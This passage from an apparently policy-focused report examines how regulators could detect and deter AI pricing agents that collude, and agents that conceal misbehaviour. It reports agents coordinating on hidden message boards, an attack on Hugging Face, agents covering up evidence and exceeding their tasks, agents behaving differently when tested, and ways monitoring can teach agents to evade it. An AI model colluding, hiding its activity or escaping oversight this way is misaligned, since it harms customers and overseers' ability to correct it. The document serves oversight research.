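An earlier draft of AB 325 suggests a possible compromise. It applied a "knows or should know" test to businesses that use shared pricing algorithms, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A similar test for agents could excuse a shop that bought a popular agent in good faith, but would not excuse one that had seen the agent collude with copies of itself in tests and knew that its competitors used the same agent.

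The words "should know" matter because a test of actual knowledge would give owners a reason not to look. Official advice could help define what a careful owner should check. The CMA already suggests that businesses test how the wording of a prompt affects the prices a language model sets, and that they explicitly tell the model not to collude.

Liability is easier to justify when agents exchange messages about prices than when the only evidence is the prices themselves. An owner can forbid an agent to discuss prices with competitors, and can search its messages for violations. The owner has no equally clear instruction that would forbid tacit collusion but still let the agent take competitors' prices into account in the ordinary way. For agents that never exchange messages, an order to change the software would protect customers without punishing owners for something they could not have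 foreseen.

### Concealment inside one company

Competition law does not cover agents that only deceive the company running them. Section 1 and Article 101 require at least two independent firms, and one company's agents all belong to the same firm. OpenAI's agents made explicit plans together, but those plans involved no agreement between competing companies.

When agents from two companies hide something together, competition law applies only if their coordination restricts competition. Other laws may still apply. The attack on Hugging Face raises questions under computer-crime law, and some AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. If an agent falsifies test results and a customer relies on them, its owner could face a claim for breach of contract.

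## How could regulators watch for it?

No single authority can see every place where agents might collude or hide what they do. Competition authorities deal with prices, financial supervisors with trades, and AI regulators with the companies that build models.

### Who can see what

| Setting | Who is best placed to watch | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and pricing software | Competition authority | Posted prices, plus instructions and model names once it investigates | Sellers' costs |
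| Online marketplaces | Marketplace operator | Every price change, messages on its site, seller ratings | Sellers' instructions and messages sent elsewhere |
| Trading | Financial supervisor | Orders and trades by each firm | How each algorithm works |
| Procurement | The buyer and the competition authority | All bids, including losing ones | Bidders' instructions |
| AI laboratories | AI regulator or institute | Reported incidents, plus logs if it has access | Anything the laboratory did not record |
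| One firm's own agents | The firm | Everything it chose to record | A reason to tell anyone |

A marketplace operator is often best placed to detect collusion among agents but has the least incentive to act. If it earns a percentage of each sale, higher prices may even increase its income.

Financial supervisors start with better records. EU rules already require trading firms to tag each order with a code identifying the algorithm responsible. The code doesn't show how the algorithm works or whether another firm bought the same one, so a supervisor would still have to ask.

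The hardest case is a group of shops whose agents message one another over the public internet, because no operator holds all the messages. Reid and colleagues set out who can act on each risk from interacting agents, and identify risks that no existing body can handle.

### Guidance for companies

Several governments published guidance on agents in 2026. In January, Singapore published a voluntary framework under which companies should limit in advance what their agents can do and keep people accountable for them. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues is more specific about agents that cross company boundaries, but it contains no policy recommendations.

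The US guidance responds most directly to incidents like the one at OpenAI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It advises them to limit communication between agents to intended channels, "to prevent unauthorized coordination", and to use infrastructure only once where possible.

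Single-use infrastructure would probably have prevented the message boards at OpenAI, where thousands of agents installed software from the same store. It costs more to run, and it doesn't stop pricing agents from coordinating through public prices.

### Registers and logs

A register of pricing agents would record which model each seller uses and when the seller changes it. Without such a register, Assad and colleagues had to infer which German petrol stations used pricing software from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour. Software suppliers could file the entries for all their customers, which would spare small shops most of the work.

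Only authorities should be able to read the register. If sellers knew which agents their competitors used, they could predict those competitors' reactions more easily, which might help them keep prices high.

A bill in the US Congress would help with the related problem of working out who each agent belongs to. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards that help companies identify the agents on their networks and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

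A register is of limited use without logs of agents' instructions, messages and prices. Storing these logs is probably less of a burden than reading them, since the main board at OpenAI alone held about 1.2 million entries after less than a week. Agents must not be able to edit the logs. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

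### Test markets

A competition authority could put copies of popular agents in a simulated market and see whether they keep prices high. It would need many runs to catch rare behaviour. If the agents collude in one run in 20, the chance of seeing collusion at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 runs and 95 per cent for 60.

The authority would have to repeat the test with different instructions, because prices changed substantially when Fish and colleagues changed a few lines of the instructions in their experiment. Testing ten agents with five sets of instructions each would take 3,000 runs. Sellers' real instructions would make the best test, but the authority might need legal powers to get them.

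An agent that passes a test could still collude in a real market. Claude Opus 4.8 often recognised that its vending-machine business was a simulation, and other agents might behave better when they suspect a test. A failed test is more informative because it gives the authority a reason to examine the shops that use that agent.

### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents mainly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the agents injured nobody. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more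 regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Separate draft guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, define serious incidents by their actual or potential consequences, particularly harm to people or critical systems. Collusion that raises prices by a few per cent would fit that definition poorly.

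The US guidance uses a broader category, the "control incident", which covers any significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has set on an agent's task, or people's ability to oversee it, even if no outsider is harmed. For example, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US government website.

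OpenAI's message boards would count as a control incident. The first notes agents left in the software store, in May, might have counted as a "near-miss", an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The guidance also provides channels for reporting near-misses, so the government could have heard about the problem two months before the attack.

Even this broad definition would usually exclude tacit collusion between shops, because an agent whose task is to set profitable prices does not break its owner's rules by keeping prices high. Incident reports are therefore much more likely to reveal concealment than price collusion, unless owners forbid collusion and check for it.

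Deadlines also help only after someone notices the problem. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected it.

### Access for outside investigators

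Two weeks after Hugging Face announced its breach, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the deepest investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

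Wijk and colleagues had much less access than this at OpenAI. They could not run the research model and agreed not to study its training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

OpenAI also chose to let the investigators in. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can work with outside groups such as METR.

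Outside testers might catch problems earlier if they had permanent access to laboratories. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they should work inside laboratories with the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught behaviour that arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such a tester. However, the order of events at OpenAI supports it, since agents built the first message board during training.

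### Enforced rules in a simulated market

Monitoring is more useful if detected collusion has consequences. *Institutional AI* tested this with two simulated firms that each decided how much of two goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one good. The paper classed collusion as severe if, for example, sales of a good were over 80 per cent more concentrated than under competition.

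The experiment compared markets with no rules, markets where the agents' instructions prohibited collusion, and markets with enforced public rules. In the last kind, a program checked the firms' output every round. It first issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and as a last resort it suspended a firm. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines. Each version had 90 runs:

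| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average combined profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference. With GPT-5 Mini, average collusion even rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Fines deter collusion only if firms are likely enough to receive them. The simulated regulator could impose them reliably because it saw every firm's exact output in every round. A real authority sees much less, so the same fines would deter less.

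The fall to 5.6 per cent probably also overstates the benefit to customers. The program that imposed fines used the same measures of market division as the researchers' collusion score, so firms could have learned to stay below the thresholds while still holding back output. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds. Combined profit fell by 16 per cent, but that figure includes the fines, so it does not show how much prices fell.

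### Marketplace rules and different models

A marketplace can also make collusion less attractive without detecting it. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show a seller to more customers if it cuts its price. Their simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that such rules can lower prices, but that the rules may have to depend on sellers' past behaviour and favour some sellers over others.

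A change to the earlier example shows why past behaviour matters. In that example, colluding was worth 500 to a seller and undercutting only 270, because undercutting brought in 90 in the first week but only 20 a week after that. If the marketplace lets the seller that cut its price first keep the most prominent position, that seller might earn 46 a week during the price war instead of 20. With the same discount factor of 0.9, undercutting is then worth 90 + 0.9 × 46 ÷ 0.1 = 504, so collusion no longer pays.

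One drawback of the rule is that a newcomer with an equally good offer would get fewer customers. The rule also works only if the operator wants lower prices, and the operator could undermine it by selling the best positions.

Regulators could also require competing sellers to use different models, though this may not reduce collusion. Copies of one model often start at the same price, and a flaw in a popular model could affect many markets at once. But in *Institutional AI*, when there were no rules, pairs of firms on different models averaged 3.2 on the collusion scale, compared with 3.0 for pairs on the same model. Lee's mixed markets did not reliably have lower prices either.

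Requiring competing sellers to use different models would also be awkward to apply. Three companies dominate the market for AI agents, so a fourth seller would have to use a much less common product. The evidence is too weak to justify this. Recording which models sellers use would cost less and could eventually show whether mixing them helps.

### Confidentiality and candour

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Transcripts can contain customer data or details of security flaws, and a shop's instructions may reveal its commercial strategy. Hoefer adds that a candid incident report can be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, because it records what the company knew and when.

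Two recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports handled confidential material differently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which lets readers judge how much the secrecy matters.

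A public authority could use similar terms. To encourage early reports, a law could stop plaintiffs from using near-miss reports in court while still letting them obtain the underlying logs. Companies would then risk less by reporting candidly, but could not protect evidence by putting it in a report.

### Living with false alarms

Regulators can afford false alarms if their first response is cheap. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, a screen flagged 114, of which only 16 were colluding. If an authority began by asking each flagged seller for its instructions and messages, at $2,000 per market, it would spend $228,000, or about $14,000 for each colluding market. Fully investigating all 114 markets at $500,000 each would cost $57 million, or about $3.6 million for each colluding market.

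The enforced rules in *Institutional AI* followed the same principle. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across the 90 runs but suspended firms only 12 times. It blocked another 244 suspension requests because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Even so, firms received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The study does not report how many of these warnings and penalties were mistakes, and real businesses would object to frequent fines for conduct that might be innocent.

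### When firms and agents adapt

If a marketplace starts reading messages between agents, sellers can move their agents' conversations elsewhere. Agents can also do this on their own, as they did when they built new message boards after OpenAI erased the first. An operator can require agents to negotiate only on its site, but would struggle to enforce this on an agent that also has email.

Monitoring may also teach agents to hide collusion. If a developer uses a monitor's alarms to train an agent, the training rewards the agent equally for not colluding and for colluding in ways the monitor misses. *Institutional AI* suggests training agents on cases and penalties from its enforced rules, which would carry this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly says that when safety tests are published, it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour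 or only taught it to pass them.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the result. Authorities could likewise change their test markets regularly and keep some tests secret. Outsiders can also help by trying to fool the monitors. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

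Price collusion is harder to disguise than the intent behind a message, because it works only if customers pay more. An agent can learn to make its plans sound innocent, but a regulator that independently collects data on prices and costs can still notice suspicious prices.
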